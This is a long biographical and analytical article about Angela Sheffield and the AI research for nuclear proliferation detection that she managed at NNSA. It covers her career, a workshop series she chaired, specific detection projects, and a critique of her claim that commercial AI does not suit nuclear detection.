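# Angela Sheffield: a career in artificial intelligence for nuclear nonproliferation and defense

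## Education, Air Force service and work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

Angela M. Sheffield is an American operations research analyst and former Air Force officer who managed artificial intelligence (AI) research for the US government office that develops ways to detect foreign nuclear weapons work. She has worked in most of the kinds of institutions that make and use such technology: the armed forces, a national laboratory, a federal agency and the defense industry. She has argued publicly that AI built for commercial customers does not meet the needs of nuclear security, which bears on whether governments should buy AI or develop their own.

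### Nuclear proliferation detection

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress established in 2000, is a semi-autonomous agency within the US Department of Energy. According to the agency's *About NNSA*, it maintains the country's nuclear weapons, works to reduce the global danger from weapons of mass destruction, provides the Navy with nuclear propulsion and responds to radiological emergencies. Sheffield later joined its Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Research and Development (the "nonproliferation research office"). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes the office's priority as research to detect, locate and characterize foreign nuclear weapon programs. Much of that research takes place at universities, companies and, above all, the national laboratories.

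The Department of Energy owns these large research laboratories, and contractors run most of them. Several date back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Sheffield worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Richland, Washington. The laboratories are useful for detection research because they employ people who understand how weapons material is made, and because some of them operate nuclear facilities where researchers can test their methods.

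One example is a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which Nageswara Rao and colleagues summarized in Idaho National Laboratory's *Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection* (2021), a booklet of workshop abstracts and biographies. One of Oak Ridge's plants dissolves irradiated material to extract radioactive isotopes. Dissolving spent reactor fuel is also a step in separating plutonium for a bomb. The process releases radioactive isotopes, which travel to the plant's exhaust stack, where a sensor records their gamma rays. Rao and colleagues trained a program to detect from those readings whether a dissolution was under way. They used the isotopes' decay chains to decide which readings the program should use, and the half-lives to decide how long a stretch of readings it should cover. Because the plant was American, they could check the program's results against a record of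 the plant's operations, which a foreign government would not supply.

*Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021), which Sheffield co-wrote, defines proliferation detection as detecting and characterizing attempts by states or other groups to acquire nuclear weapons or the related technology, materials or knowledge. In an interview for the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Meet the female veteran working in STEM to shape artificial intelligence* (2021), she explained that many US detection technologies are used to detect special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and equipment that only a weapons program needs. These signs tend to appear late. Before it has nuclear material, a state has to gain knowledge by training or recruiting scientists and doing research, and it has to buy parts. Each of these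 activities can leave early indicators in publications, company records or shipping data.

The earlier a government detects a nuclear weapons program, the more it can do about it. While the program is still trying to buy equipment, customs officers can stop a shipment and diplomats can put pressure on the seller. Once the program has enough plutonium for a weapon, those measures come too late to prevent the hardest step. Sheffield told NNSA that the new technologies would give the United States "more options for intervention and response". In an abstract that Idaho National Laboratory printed in the same booklet, Adam Seybert and Robert Prins of the US Army wrote that early detection lowers the threat of strategic surprise.

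Early indicators are also harder to interpret. A paper on reactor physics or an order for precision machine parts has many innocent explanations, while a gamma-ray spectrum that shows plutonium has few. Sheffield said in the interview that not all nuclear research helps anyone build a bomb, and that it takes a weapons expert to tell which research does.

She also said that it had "never been possible" to develop technologies that detect such indicators. That is an overstatement if she meant that nobody had built such tools. In the same month, also in the Idaho National Laboratory booklet, Maria Glenski and colleagues at PNNL described existing efforts to find nuclear expertise by mapping which scientific papers are cited together. They complained that these efforts mostly covered publications in English and ignored the papers' content. Tools of this type therefore existed by 2021, but they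 had large gaps, and AI offered a way to fill some of them.

### Education and the Air Force

Nearly all public information about Sheffield's early career comes from short biographies, most of them written for events where she spoke. They give no years but agree that she earned a bachelor's degree in economics at the US Air Force Academy and a master's in operations research at Kansas State University, served as an active-duty Air Force officer, and then went to PNNL.

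That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the biographies copy one another. The one in the Idaho booklet of February 2021 shares whole sentences with one in *AI For Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a June 2022 post on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity. Two later biographies, both titled *Angela Sheffield*, share most of their sentences with each other. One is from the Potomac Officers Club, which holds events for government officials and contractors, and the other is from NucleCast, a podcast on nuclear deterrence. Speakers or their employers usually supply such texts. This hardly matters for facts like degrees and postings, since a false entry would be easy to expose and would gain her little, but it matters more for claims about her influence.

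Sources differ on where Sheffield earned her economics degree. The Lifeboat Foundation attributes it to the Air Force Academy "and Duke University", while the Potomac Officers Club and NucleCast name only the Academy, which is the better-supported version. None of the biographies makes clear whether she took a separate degree at Duke or only some courses.

Sheffield's master's degree is in operations research, a branch of applied mathematics that aims to improve decisions and processes. The publisher Wiley describes the field in roughly these terms at the front of *Applied Risk Analysis for Guiding Homeland Security Policy and Decisions*, a 2021 collection edited by the PNNL researchers Chatterjee, Brigantic and Waterworth. Suppose, for example, that an agency has three radiation detectors to divide between two ports. Analysts think a smuggler will choose port A with a probability of 0.6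 and port B with a probability of 0.4, and each detector independently catches half of what passes it. Three detectors at port A would catch 87.5 percent of attempts there and none at port B, or about 53 percent overall (0.6 × 0.875). Two at port A and one at port B would catch 65 percent (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5), the most of any split. If the smuggler can find out where the detectors are, the original probabilities no longer hold, and the analyst has to model the smuggler's choice as well.

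The Air Force uses such methods widely. Its *2017 INFORMS Prize* (2017), a nomination for an award from the field's main professional society, cites work on aircraft repair, nuclear deterrence after the Cold War and the design of weapons tests.

Sheffield spent seven years on active duty, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration. The Potomac Officers Club lists two assignments. One was in directed-energy weapons research with the 711th Human Performance Wing, a part of the Air Force Research Laboratory that studies how people perform in military systems and how those systems affect them. Directed-energy weapons use lasers or microwaves instead of projectiles. Her other assignment was in technical intelligence at the National Air and Space Intelligence Center in Ohio, where analysts assess what foreign aircraft, missiles and spacecraft can do. The Idaho booklet similarly describes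 her as an operations research analyst who specialized in the research, development and technical intelligence of American and adversary weapons.

Her day-to-day work in either place is not public, as is normal for such jobs. She told NNSA that as an intelligence analyst she made assessments "using limited information" that informed decisions by US leaders at the highest level. She concluded from this that analysts across the government have to deliver their judgments on time, whether or not scientists have finished the tools that would improve them, and she returned to this point later in her career.

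### Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

Sheffield joined PNNL as a senior scientist, according to NucleCast. In the NNSA interview, she said she found her start there intimidating. Colleagues liked to say that they knew they were not the smartest person in the room, and she said it too. Then she noticed that when somebody raised a hard scientific question or an unsolved security problem, the people she thought smarter often did not take it up. After waiting a while for them to do so, she began taking up these problems herself.

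According to a biography from Idaho National Laboratory, Sheffield led teams that built models and simulations of the risk from weapons of mass destruction to inform national policy, and she led efforts to create technical methods for detecting nuclear weapons development, with an emphasis on AI and machine learning.

Risk modeling of this kind is operations research applied to rare and deliberate events. Chatterjee and colleagues divide risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and a common way to combine them is to multiply:

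risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that somebody attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm that follows. In the example of the two ports, the smuggler's choice is part of the threat, the 35 percent of attempts that get past the detectors are the vulnerability, and the damage a smuggled device would do is the consequence. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss, which officials can use to compare a detector at a port with, say, better intelligence on smugglers. The threat is usually the hardest to estimate because nuclear terrorism has no track record, so modelers have to rely on expert judgment or on assumptions about what an adversary wants.

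PNNL was already assessing radiological and nuclear risk before AI became central to its detection work. *Employing the radiological and nuclear risk assessment methods (RNRAM)* (Brigantic and Eddy, 2014) described a tool that computes the components of risk in linked modules, so that planners can compare arrangements of detection systems and add modules for new threats. Sheffield is not an author of the paper, so it shows the type of problem her field worked on at the laboratory but not her own part in it.

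The biographies name no projects for the other strand, but a later example from PNNL illustrates what the work can involve. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2023) reported that its analysts, with colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, had used a transformer to look for suspicious activity at reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, learns how much weight to give each part of a sequence. The analysts reasoned that a plant's measurements over time form a sequence much as the words of a sentence do.

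The boldest claim about Sheffield's work at PNNL appears in biographies from her time with defense contractors. The Potomac Officers Club writes that the approaches she "pioneered" there are "now central to U.S. strategy" against nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and that they laid the foundation for national and defense AI. NucleCast describes two such approaches, using AI to detect weaker signals and to find warning signs in unconventional sources of data. The earlier biography in the Idaho booklet covers the same years but doesn't make this claim. In 2021 NNSA, then her employer, wrote that she had "transformed" its AI work, but this referred to the job she took after PNNL.

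PNNL researched both approaches, but other people are credited with the work. The Idaho booklet credits Jesse Ward with co-leading a 2018 project that trained neural networks to classify data from radiation detectors in the laboratory's underground facility. It also includes an abstract by Sannisth Soni, Svitlana Volkova and colleagues, who tested whether police reports and construction permits could help explain alarms from radiation sensors in Washington, DC. In her 2021 slides, *Opportunities and Challenges for AI-Enhanced Decision Making in Nuclear Proliferation Detection*, Sheffield cited Emily Mace of PNNL, who used AI to improve algorithms that help detect nuclear explosions. Sheffield may still have played an important role, since someone who leads teams and wins support for an idea may publish few papers. But no independent evidence has emerged that she originated either approach,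 or that US strategy rests on them.

A more concrete record of her laboratory work may exist under another surname. The third editor of the risk analysis collection is Angela M. Waterworth, a senior research scientist at PNNL. Chatterjee and colleagues report that Waterworth holds the same two degrees as Sheffield, from the same two institutions, and describe her Air Force career in almost the same words that the Idaho booklet uses for Sheffield's. Waterworth was also advising NNSA's nonproliferation research office on data science. No source states that Waterworth and Sheffield are the same person, so this is an inference, though the overlap is hard to explain otherwise.

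Waterworth, who may be Sheffield, led projects on nuclear smuggling and on the emergency response to biological weapons. In these projects, her teams forecast the cost and performance of security systems and worked out how best to allocate resources. She and her two fellow editors wrote the book's chapter on methods of modeling risk for national security, which reviews the field from the 1960s onward. The three signed the preface in Richland in November 2018, which would put Sheffield at PNNL by then if she is Waterworth.

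It would also suggest that she moved to NNSA gradually. Laboratory scientists often advise the agency while remaining on their laboratory's staff. Tammie Borders, the lead author of the workshop report, held such a post in the same office while on the staff of Idaho National Laboratory, and Waterworth's biography describes the same arrangement with PNNL. The exact dates Sheffield joined PNNL and NNSA remain unknown, but by February 2021 she was NNSA's senior program manager for AI and data science.

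## Managing AI research at NNSA

A senior program manager at NNSA chooses research for the government to fund, and scientists elsewhere carry it out. Sheffield's portfolio covered AI, advanced mathematics and statistics, and research computing, according to her biography from Idaho National Laboratory. Marc Wonders, a nuclear engineer who spent a year in the office on a fellowship, described some of the work in PNNL's *Graduate Fellow Explores Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2021). He joined calls with researchers across the national laboratories, learned about most of the projects the office funded, and took part in the funding process.

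Some of the money went to universities. NNSA's *Four researchers share their cutting-edge work in AI for national security* (2021) describes how Abbas Jinia, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, was trying to improve the scanning of cargo containers for nuclear material. The scanner fires radiation into a container, and any uranium or plutonium inside gives off neutrons. But the beam also sends many photons into the detector, and their signals overlap with those of the neutrons. Standard software discards the overlapping signals. According to Borders and colleagues, Jinia's neural networks recovered 19 percent of the neutron signals that would otherwise be lost.

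Sheffield also had to know what the users of such tools needed. She listed these users in a keynote that Borders and colleagues summarized. NNSA's own nonproliferation staff help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, check that states do not divert material to weapons. Intelligence agencies look for hidden programs, the Defense Department plans operations against weapons of mass destruction, and the Department of Homeland Security works to trace misused nuclear material. Her NucleCast biography adds the State Department. The keynote summary also credits her office with leading the government's AI research for national security. That is a broad claim, since the Defense Department also funds AI research, and the plan cited to support it covers only nuclear defense research.

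These users differ in how many false alarms they will accept from a detection system. Emma Hague, chief data scientist for foreign nuclear programs at the Department of Energy's intelligence office, said at the same workshop that analysts usually prefer a model that misses few real cases, even if it raises more false alarms. Sheffield stressed in her keynote that decisions about diplomacy, military operations or economic measures leave little tolerance for false alarms.

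Both can be right, because a model's errors matter more for some decisions than for others. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 companies traffic in nuclear equipment, and that a model catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It produces about 109 names, 100 of them innocent. An analyst who can check 109 companies by hand would find the list useful, but an official who stopped ships based only on the model's output would be wrong more than nine times in ten. Hague wanted researchers and analysts to settle the balance together, early in a project. In her 2021 slides, Sheffield similarly advised researchers to design for a particular decision and to expect analysts to use any new tool alongside their existing ones.

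Her official biography does not give a starting date for the post, but she had probably started by September 2020, when a workshop series she chaired began. NNSA still quoted her as a senior program manager in July 2021. Her slides from that year list the Eisenhower School of the National Defense University beside NNSA and give a student email address. In June 2022 the Lifeboat Foundation described her as a student there on detail from NNSA, where she still held her title. She therefore probably stopped managing the portfolio day to day in the second half of 2021. Neither her official biography nor NNSA's two 2021 articles about her work give the portfolio's budget.

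### The research strategy

In her 2021 interview with the National Nuclear Security Administration, Sheffield compared her strategy to the Manhattan Project. The wartime scientists had directed their research toward one goal, building an atomic bomb, and she wanted to direct AI research toward detecting nuclear proliferation. She said the work was too complex for any single project and was spread across hundreds of efforts at the national laboratories.

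Sheffield argued for a common goal because researchers constantly have to choose which options to drop, what to assume and where to approximate. For instance, a team building a program to read one sensor might tune it to score as well as possible on the team's own test, or accept a slightly lower score so that another team can combine the program's output with satellite images. The second choice is more attractive if both teams are working toward detection.

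The comparison with the Manhattan Project has limits. That project had a single command with authority over its sites, while Sheffield managed one portfolio in one office. One test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed whether the project's bomb worked, but success in detection is much harder to recognize because nobody can count the weapons programs that a system has missed.

Sheffield also drew a parallel with the industries that grew out of the Manhattan Project. She believed that nuclear detection was so demanding that work on it would advance the entire field of AI. Her office wanted to set directions for university researchers and for basic research programs such as those of the National Science Foundation. In at least one later case, nuclear work instead drew on an advance from elsewhere in AI. The transformer, which PNNL's analysts applied to reprocessing plants in 2023, came out of Google's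 research on machine translation.

The portfolio had five research areas:

- explainability techniques, which help people find out why a system gave its answer
- domain-aware methods, which add expert knowledge or physical models to the data
- robust AI models
- highly specialized AI systems
- the curation and generation of data sets

In *You go to war with the data you have*, a June 2021 article on the defense technology news site C4ISRNET, Sheffield presented this research as an effort to address the weaknesses of standard AI models. In PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021), she justified the work on explainability by saying that people who make national security decisions demand transparency from the technology they use.

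A robust model keeps working when conditions differ from those in its training. At Sheffield's second workshop, Rushil Anirudh of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presented one approach to robustness, a program that cleans up distorted inputs before they reach a classifier. It raised the classifier's accuracy from 7.2 to 46.4 percent on images with one type of blur and from 25.5 to 45.5 percent on images with missing pixels, which still left more than half the images in each test misclassified.

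Sheffield told PNNL (2021) that in national security, more or better data often does not exist. The laboratories therefore made their own data sets. In a project called Multi-Informatics for Nuclear Operations Scenarios (MINOS), which her office funded, researchers placed sensors around nuclear facilities at Oak Ridge while the staff went on with their normal work. One task was to detect shipments of nuclear material in a heavily shielded container. Other vehicles, including the laundry truck, also gave off detectable radiation. Such complications make the data more useful because a real site would have them too. But data from a few American facilities cannot represent every route to a bomb, as Sheffield acknowledged in her keynote.

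### The workshop series

Sheffield was general chair of Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection, a workshop series that brought researchers together with the agencies that might use their work. The first workshop, on explainability, took place online on September 15 and 16, 2020. It had over 170 participants, three keynotes, eight technical talks and two panels. Borders and colleagues report that its main lesson was to let the end use determine the method.

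The second, on domain-aware methods, was held online on February 23 and 24, 2021, with over 250 participants, four keynotes, 22 technical talks and a closing panel. The organizers chose the technical talks competitively after a call for papers and included students for the first time. They grouped the talks by problem, such as sparse data or early detection, instead of by technique, so researchers would start from what an agency needed.

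The agenda from Idaho National Laboratory lists 22 technical talks, of which national laboratories gave 14, universities six, and the Army and another NNSA office one each. No speaker came from a company, although NNSA had said that month that industry partners were contributing to the workshops. The program therefore included nobody from a commercial AI developer who could dispute the organizers' view that commercial AI was inadequate for this work.

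Sheffield told the National Nuclear Security Administration that her team committed to balanced gender representation in all parts of its workshops. She also urged research managers to include women and underrepresented groups at rates that match the US population, and advised organizers who could not think of anyone suitable to ask a colleague for a name. The February program met her standard in the roles that the organizers filled by invitation. Women gave all four keynotes, made up the whole closing panel and chaired two of the four technical sessions. Only five of the 22 technical talks had a woman among the listed presenters, but the organizers had less control over these because they could choose only from the proposals they received.

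It is unclear whether the third workshop took place. In May 2021 Wonders told PNNL that one more workshop would complete the series, and on July 9 NNSA announced it for that month. Its subject was to be data fusion, which means analyzing different kinds of data, such as sensor readings and text, within one model. No agenda, report or later account has turned up. This is weak evidence that the workshop was cancelled, since PNNL's web page for the February 2021 report is dated September 2023, and a report on the third workshop may never have been made public. The office continued with the subject in August 2023, when it sponsored a workshop on radiological data fusion at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL). LBNL planned to present the findings of a study there that the office had also sponsored. The announcement does not connect this workshop with Sheffield's series.

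### Projects on early indicators

Several projects Sheffield described looked for early indicators. One used AI to map the relationships between research communities and track nuclear research around the world. She pointed out that nobody can find such research simply by typing "nuclear weapons-usable research" into Google Scholar. NNSA has published little about the method. The biography of Boian Alexandrov of Los Alamos National Laboratory mentions an office project called Scientific Leadership Identification and Characterization, which may be part of the same effort. Alexandrov specializes in mathematical techniques that break large tables of data into a few underlying patterns.

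Maria Glenski and Svitlana Volkova led the text analysis at PNNL. Their team used 638 keywords in several languages to collect 931,295 papers, then built a network of 303 million links connecting the papers to scientists, topics, places, journals and funding agencies. NNSA says the research also drew on public IAEA documents and expert knowledge.

The program combined the text of the papers with information about their authors, locations and funding. From this it computed a vector, or list of numbers, for each concept, with similar concepts receiving similar vectors. Such a method can, for example, place a Russian term close to its English equivalent without a dictionary if the two appear in similar papers by similar authors. The team wanted the program to describe what expertise a country has or wants, how it got or will get it, and what it needed to do so. They also wanted it to support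 predictions and counterfactual questions, such as how a country's expertise would have developed without a certain foreign partner.

By February 2021 the team had achieved only part of this. According to Borders and colleagues, the program could tell nuclear papers from others and gave some insight into research teams' expertise. The team's abstract still listed inference and prediction among the next steps. Identifying nuclear papers is easier than recognizing which of them would help somebody build a bomb.

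Another project was designed to search intelligence from several agencies for evidence that foreign companies were trafficking in equipment or material for nuclear weapons, which the government could use to intercept shipments. Sheffield described the method only in general terms, as AI that learns from weapons experts, computational models and several sources of data.

Borders and colleagues report that the office's research on combining data had found the most promising approach was to place the sources in a single structure, such as a Bayesian network, instead of pooling everything and hoping that a pattern would appear. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how events influence one another, with a probability attached to each link.

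A program that pools reports from different agencies can easily count the same evidence twice, whereas a network can include the link between the reports. Suppose that one company in 1,000 is a front for a weapons program. One agency reports that a company has hidden owners, which is 20 times as likely for a front as for an honest firm. Another reports a suspicious order, which is 30 times as likely for a front. If the two reports are independent, the odds that the company is a front rise from 1:999 to 600:999, a probability of about 38 percent. But if the second agency inferred the order from the first agency's report, its report adds nothing, and the probability is only about 2 percent. NNSA has not disclosed whether the procurement project used such a model.

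### Evidence of operational use

The organizers of the February 2021 workshop, hosted by Idaho National Laboratory, wrote on its web page that government partners were already using the office's AI systems "to successfully detect nuclear proliferation". They offered this as proof that they were doing the right research, but did not name any agency, system or case.

Other statements from those months were more cautious. In the NNSA interview, Sheffield said that her team was working with partners to implement the procurement tools, which suggests that they were not yet in routine use. *Advanced Data Analytics for Proliferation Detection shares technical advances during two-day meeting* (Padilla, 2021) described another program in the field as still creating new capabilities that May. These accounts are consistent with what the organizers said, because an agency may have used one system while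 others were in development. "Detect" could mean discovering a secret program, or just better understanding activity that analysts already knew about.

Most of the published results come from tests in the United States, and some were weak. The PNNL team compared construction permits with radiation alarms in Washington and got high scores for some alerts, but Borders and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what those alerts predicted and that chance could not be ruled out.

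Classification explains much of the gap. If an agency revealed that shipping records had exposed a front company, traffickers would change how they ship. Secrecy covers failures too, so outsiders cannot tell how many false alarms the systems raised for each real case. It also hampers the researchers. An audience member at the workshop asked how the laboratories could share and review work as openly as other AI researchers do, and the panel advised them to plan for sharing from the start and release as much code as the rules allow.

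At least one agency had probably used one of the systems by 2021. Staff from partner agencies attended the workshop, and a plainly false claim about them would have been embarrassing. But no public evidence shows that any of the systems uncovered a weapons effort the government did not already know about. The organizers treated success as proof that the research as a whole was on the right track, but even a real success would show only that one system worked.

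## Her argument that commercial AI does not suit nuclear detection

Sheffield argued against using commercial AI for nuclear detection in her February 2021 keynote and her June article for C4ISRNET. Her Brookhaven slides from the same year give more detail on the conditions in which detection systems have to work. Most commercial AI relies on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. In the article, she wrote that deep learning needs "big, boring datasets", such as millions of everyday pictures, and suits uses where a wrong answer matters little. Mark Greaves, a scientist at the laboratory, told PNNL that a mistaken lawn mower recommendation from Amazon does little harm, but a mistaken probability that a country has a nuclear weapon is a far larger problem.

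### Why detection is hard for AI

Few states or groups have tried to build nuclear weapons, so an AI system has few examples to learn from. Data can be scarce even at a cooperative site. According to Borders and colleagues, Garrison Flynn of Los Alamos tried to estimate the power level of a research reactor at Oak Ridge from nearby sensors. The data included only five events in which the reactor ran at partial power, so Flynn's team trained its model on four and tested it on the fifth.

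The signals are often faint as well. Dave Osthus, also of Los Alamos, tried to track a radioactive source at Oak Ridge with six gamma-ray detectors. Three detectors can in principle locate a source, but in the recorded transfers no more than one picked up a significant signal at a time.

Adversaries also hide what they do. Sheffield's slides listed "uncooperative operations" and "unknown unknowns" among the working conditions. As an example, Patrick O'Neal of Texas A&M University told the workshop that his university had developed a method for tracing plutonium to the reactor that made it, but that someone could cause a false result by doctoring the sample.

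The conditions in which agencies use a system also differ from those in its training data. Machine learning normally assumes that the training data and the data a system processes in use come from the same distribution. Sheffield pointed out in her keynote that this does not hold in proliferation detection, where a detector must also find indicators that its training data never contained. In the C4ISRNET article, she described the assumption instead as balanced data sets, with examples in even proportion. The keynote's version is more accurate, because developers can correct for imbalance by giving rare examples more weight, but no weighting helps with a type of facility that is missing from the data.

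Finally, errors have serious consequences, and false alarms outnumber true ones even more when real cases are rarer than in the earlier example of 10 traffickers among 10,000 companies. In an invented case, only one of 10,000 sites hides a weapons program, and a detector is 99 percent accurate on both guilty and innocent sites. It will probably flag the real program, but it will also flag about 100 innocent sites, so only about one alarm in 101 is correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent site in 10,000.

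This arithmetic also applies to a detector from a national laboratory, so it is a reason to distrust any single detector. Sheffield's argument therefore depends on whether her remedies work better than standard methods.

### The remedies

Her main remedy was domain-aware methods, which give a model knowledge that the data lack. Ashley Shields of Idaho National Laboratory told the workshop that the field had no agreed definition of these methods. Shields grouped them into five types: expert knowledge, synthetic data, combinations with other kinds of model, rules that limit the model's answers, and "soft" labels that express uncertainty.

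Developers can build such knowledge into the structure of a network. Mark Adams of Oak Ridge wanted to identify electrical signals in a building's power supply. These signals contain harmonics, which are multiples of a base frequency. A standard network connects every input to every neuron in its first layer and has to learn the pattern. Adams connected each neuron only to a base frequency and its multiples, which cut the number of adjustable weights from 1 billion to 3 million. Accuracy rose in all three types of network he tried, from 17 to 70 percent, from 20 to 81 percent and from 60 to 82 percent.

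Osthus used rules instead. In a simulation, his simplest model had the source jumping erratically around the map. Adding a speed limit made the path smoother, but it still wandered. Once he also required the source to stay on roads, the model recovered the true path. All three versions fitted the detector readings well, so a good fit alone could not have shown which one was right.

Data fusion can reduce false alarms. Suppose the invented case had a second detector that uses different data, is also 99 percent accurate, and errs independently of the first. If analysts pursue only sites that both detectors flag, about one false alarm remains alongside the one real program. The gain depends on that independence. Flynn found that adding a sensor with new information generally improved the reactor estimates, while adding one that largely repeated another generally made them worse. Besides Bayesian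 networks, Sheffield suggested combining sources within an ontology, a formal map of concepts and how they relate.

When real examples are missing, researchers can simulate them or stage the activity. Sheffield's office concentrated on sensor readings and scientific data because plenty of images and text already existed. Kary Myers of Los Alamos warned the workshop that simulated data are not equivalent to real measurements.

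Explainability is meant to let people catch a model's mistakes. Greaves argued that because the training data have gaps, a system must at least give explanations that experts can check against their own knowledge. But explanations can also mislead. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023), which Sheffield's former office funded, describes a network that researchers trained on ordinary photographs and then gave spectrograms, which are charts of a signal's frequencies over time. Experts expected a good model to focus on vertical stripes in the charts, and this one sometimes did, but closer inspection showed that it had classified those charts as "curtains".

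Sheffield's advice to design for a particular decision also matters for false alarms, because a detector can be more useful for one decision than for another. The decisions in her slides include whether to verify what a known facility does, how to intervene and where to spend resources. If analysts apply the detector from the invented case only to sites that already look suspicious, and one in ten of these hides a program, about 92 percent of its alarms will be correct. It is therefore much more useful for checking a short list of sites than for searching the world.

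### Klein's synthetic spectra

Natalie Klein of Los Alamos wanted to identify materials on the ground from an aircraft. Every material emits infrared radiation in a pattern across wavelengths that depends on its emissivity, or how efficiently it radiates at each one. The sensor doesn't record this pattern directly, because the air absorbs some of the radiation and adds its own, and the ground reflects radiation from the sky. In simplified form, the sensor receives the following at each wavelength:

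measured radiation = t × [e × B + (1 − e) × S] + A

Here t is the share of radiation that passes through the air, e is the material's emissivity, B is the radiation from a perfect emitter at the same temperature, S is the radiation arriving from the sky, and A is the radiation the air emits up toward the sensor. One material can therefore produce very different measurements on a dry day and a humid one. Collecting labeled examples of every material in all kinds of weather would take far too long.

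Klein's team used the physics to generate the examples, starting from the known emissivity of a material and computing many measurements that a sensor could plausibly record. They then trained a paired network, which receives two spectra at a time and converts each into a list of numbers. Training moves the two lists closer together if the spectra come from the same material and further apart if they do not. After training, the network can compare a new spectrum with a library containing one example of each material.

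The network separated matching from non-matching pairs about as well on test data as on training data, according to Borders and colleagues. It also grouped together spectra of materials it had not seen before. NNSA (2021) made the stronger claim that the network was accurate on "new and authentic data", which suggests real measurements, but Borders and colleagues do not specify whether the test spectra were real or simulated. If they were simulated, the network may have learned only the simulator's version of the atmosphere.

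*One-shot gas detection with transformer paired neural networks*, a later article from Sandia National Laboratories, applies a similar approach to gases. It notes that in real measurements, researchers can hardly ever be certain which pixels of an image contain the gas, which makes it difficult to measure how well a detector works.

### Grimes's domain adversarial network

Tom Grimes of PNNL worked on the separate problem of networks that learn the background instead of the signal. His team wanted to tell from a building's electrical data whether a vacuum pump was on. Other equipment in each building also drew power, and a standard network could come to rely on that equipment's patterns, which would not work in other buildings.

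A domain adversarial network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each measurement into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses the list to decide whether the pump is on. A domain predictor uses the same list to guess where the measurement came from, in this case which building. The standard objective is:

E = label error − λ × domain error

The number λ sets the weight of the domain error. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the label predictor to minimize E, while it adjusts the domain predictor to minimize its own error. The extractor can lower E by making the building harder to predict, so it learns features that reveal the pump's state but not its location. In practice, the software reverses the sign of the correction that the domain predictor sends back to the extractor.

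Grimes could also use the domain branch as a diagnostic. In one trial with the reversal switched off, the background labels alone predicted the correct class about 80 percent of the time, so a network could have used the shortcut. The labels did no better than guessing when the reversal was on.

His team trained 20 networks, and those with the extra branch made about 25 percent fewer errors than those without it. PNNL's *Sidestepping the Thin Data Problem in National Security* (2021) adds that the method did worse than a conventional one on the training data but better on later data, as one would expect if it no longer relied on a shortcut. Neither account gives the underlying error rates, so the reduction could have been from 20 errors in 100 to 15, or from four to three.

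Sheffield described the technique loosely in the C4ISRNET article. She wrote that such a network penalizes the model when it violates "a mission-informed constraint" and makes it more sensitive to the right signals. A penalty of that kind would normally look like this:

E = label error + μ × size of the violation

For Osthus's moving source, the violation could be the distance between the predicted position and the nearest road, and μ would set how much that distance counts. A domain adversarial network penalizes features that reveal where the data came from, but it has no such rule, so it can still give a physically impossible answer.

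Her wording is defensible if the constraint is that the answer should not depend on the building. An expert has to decide which differences the network should ignore, and a bad choice can discard evidence. For example, if secret facilities mostly used one type of building, a network that ignored building type would lose a clue.

### How well the argument holds up

Sheffield was promoting a program she ran. In her article, she urges other security agencies to use AI from the national laboratories, but she doesn't compare any laboratory system with a commercial product. Adams and Grimes compared networks with and without their own improvements. Their results are good evidence that expert knowledge helps, but a company could add that knowledge too.

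She also treated commercial AI as if it all learned from data alone. Companies do work on problems that involve rare events, hidden adversaries and errors with serious consequences. Banks use AI to find the few fraudulent payments among millions. One difference does support her argument, though. Customers usually report fraud, so banks soon learn which payments their systems missed, whereas a government may never learn that it missed a weapons program.

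Sheffield's premise that useful AI needs a large data set for each task has weakened more than her others since 2021. Developers train foundation models on very large general collections of text or images, and can then adapt them with relatively few examples. This had begun before her article appeared. In May 2021, PNNL researchers presented NukeLM, a domain-aware model based on RoBERTa, a language model developed commercially at Facebook. They trained RoBERTa further on abstracts from the Department of Energy's research archive so that it could sort papers by discipline. Anderson and colleagues report that this improved its accuracy over models without the full additional training.

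Later work in nuclear verification points the same way. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of a January 2025 workshop, reports that pre-trained models that handle both images and text can give useful results with very few labeled examples. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) used such models to help inspectors review surveillance images. During a training exercise, their system searched for objects overnight, and they showed the trainees the results on the last day. The trainees liked being able to search with a text prompt, which suggests that the tool is convenient but is little evidence of its accuracy. Grimes, whose pump experiment had used the kind of specialized methods Sheffield favored, was now working with general-purpose models.

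These tasks are easier than finding a secret program. Inspectors' cameras are in facilities that a state has declared, and many of the objects they record resemble things in ordinary photographs. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also reports that European inspectors, after taking part in long tests, are starting to use models trained on limited data. These examples do not show that a general-purpose model can recognize a secret plant from a faint gamma-ray or seismic signal.

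The premise about concealment still holds, and commercial AI may be making the problem worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that general-purpose AI models could replace some of the expertise a state needs to design a weapon and hide the work. Companies improve these models' scientific skills for commercial reasons, while governments have tended to improve detection after crises, as they did after discovering Iraq's secret program in 1991. The article models the contest between concealment and detection, with detection starting ahead at 50 points to 20. Allison and Herzog chose these numbers to reflect expert opinion, so the model can illustrate how the balance might shift but cannot establish the current balance.

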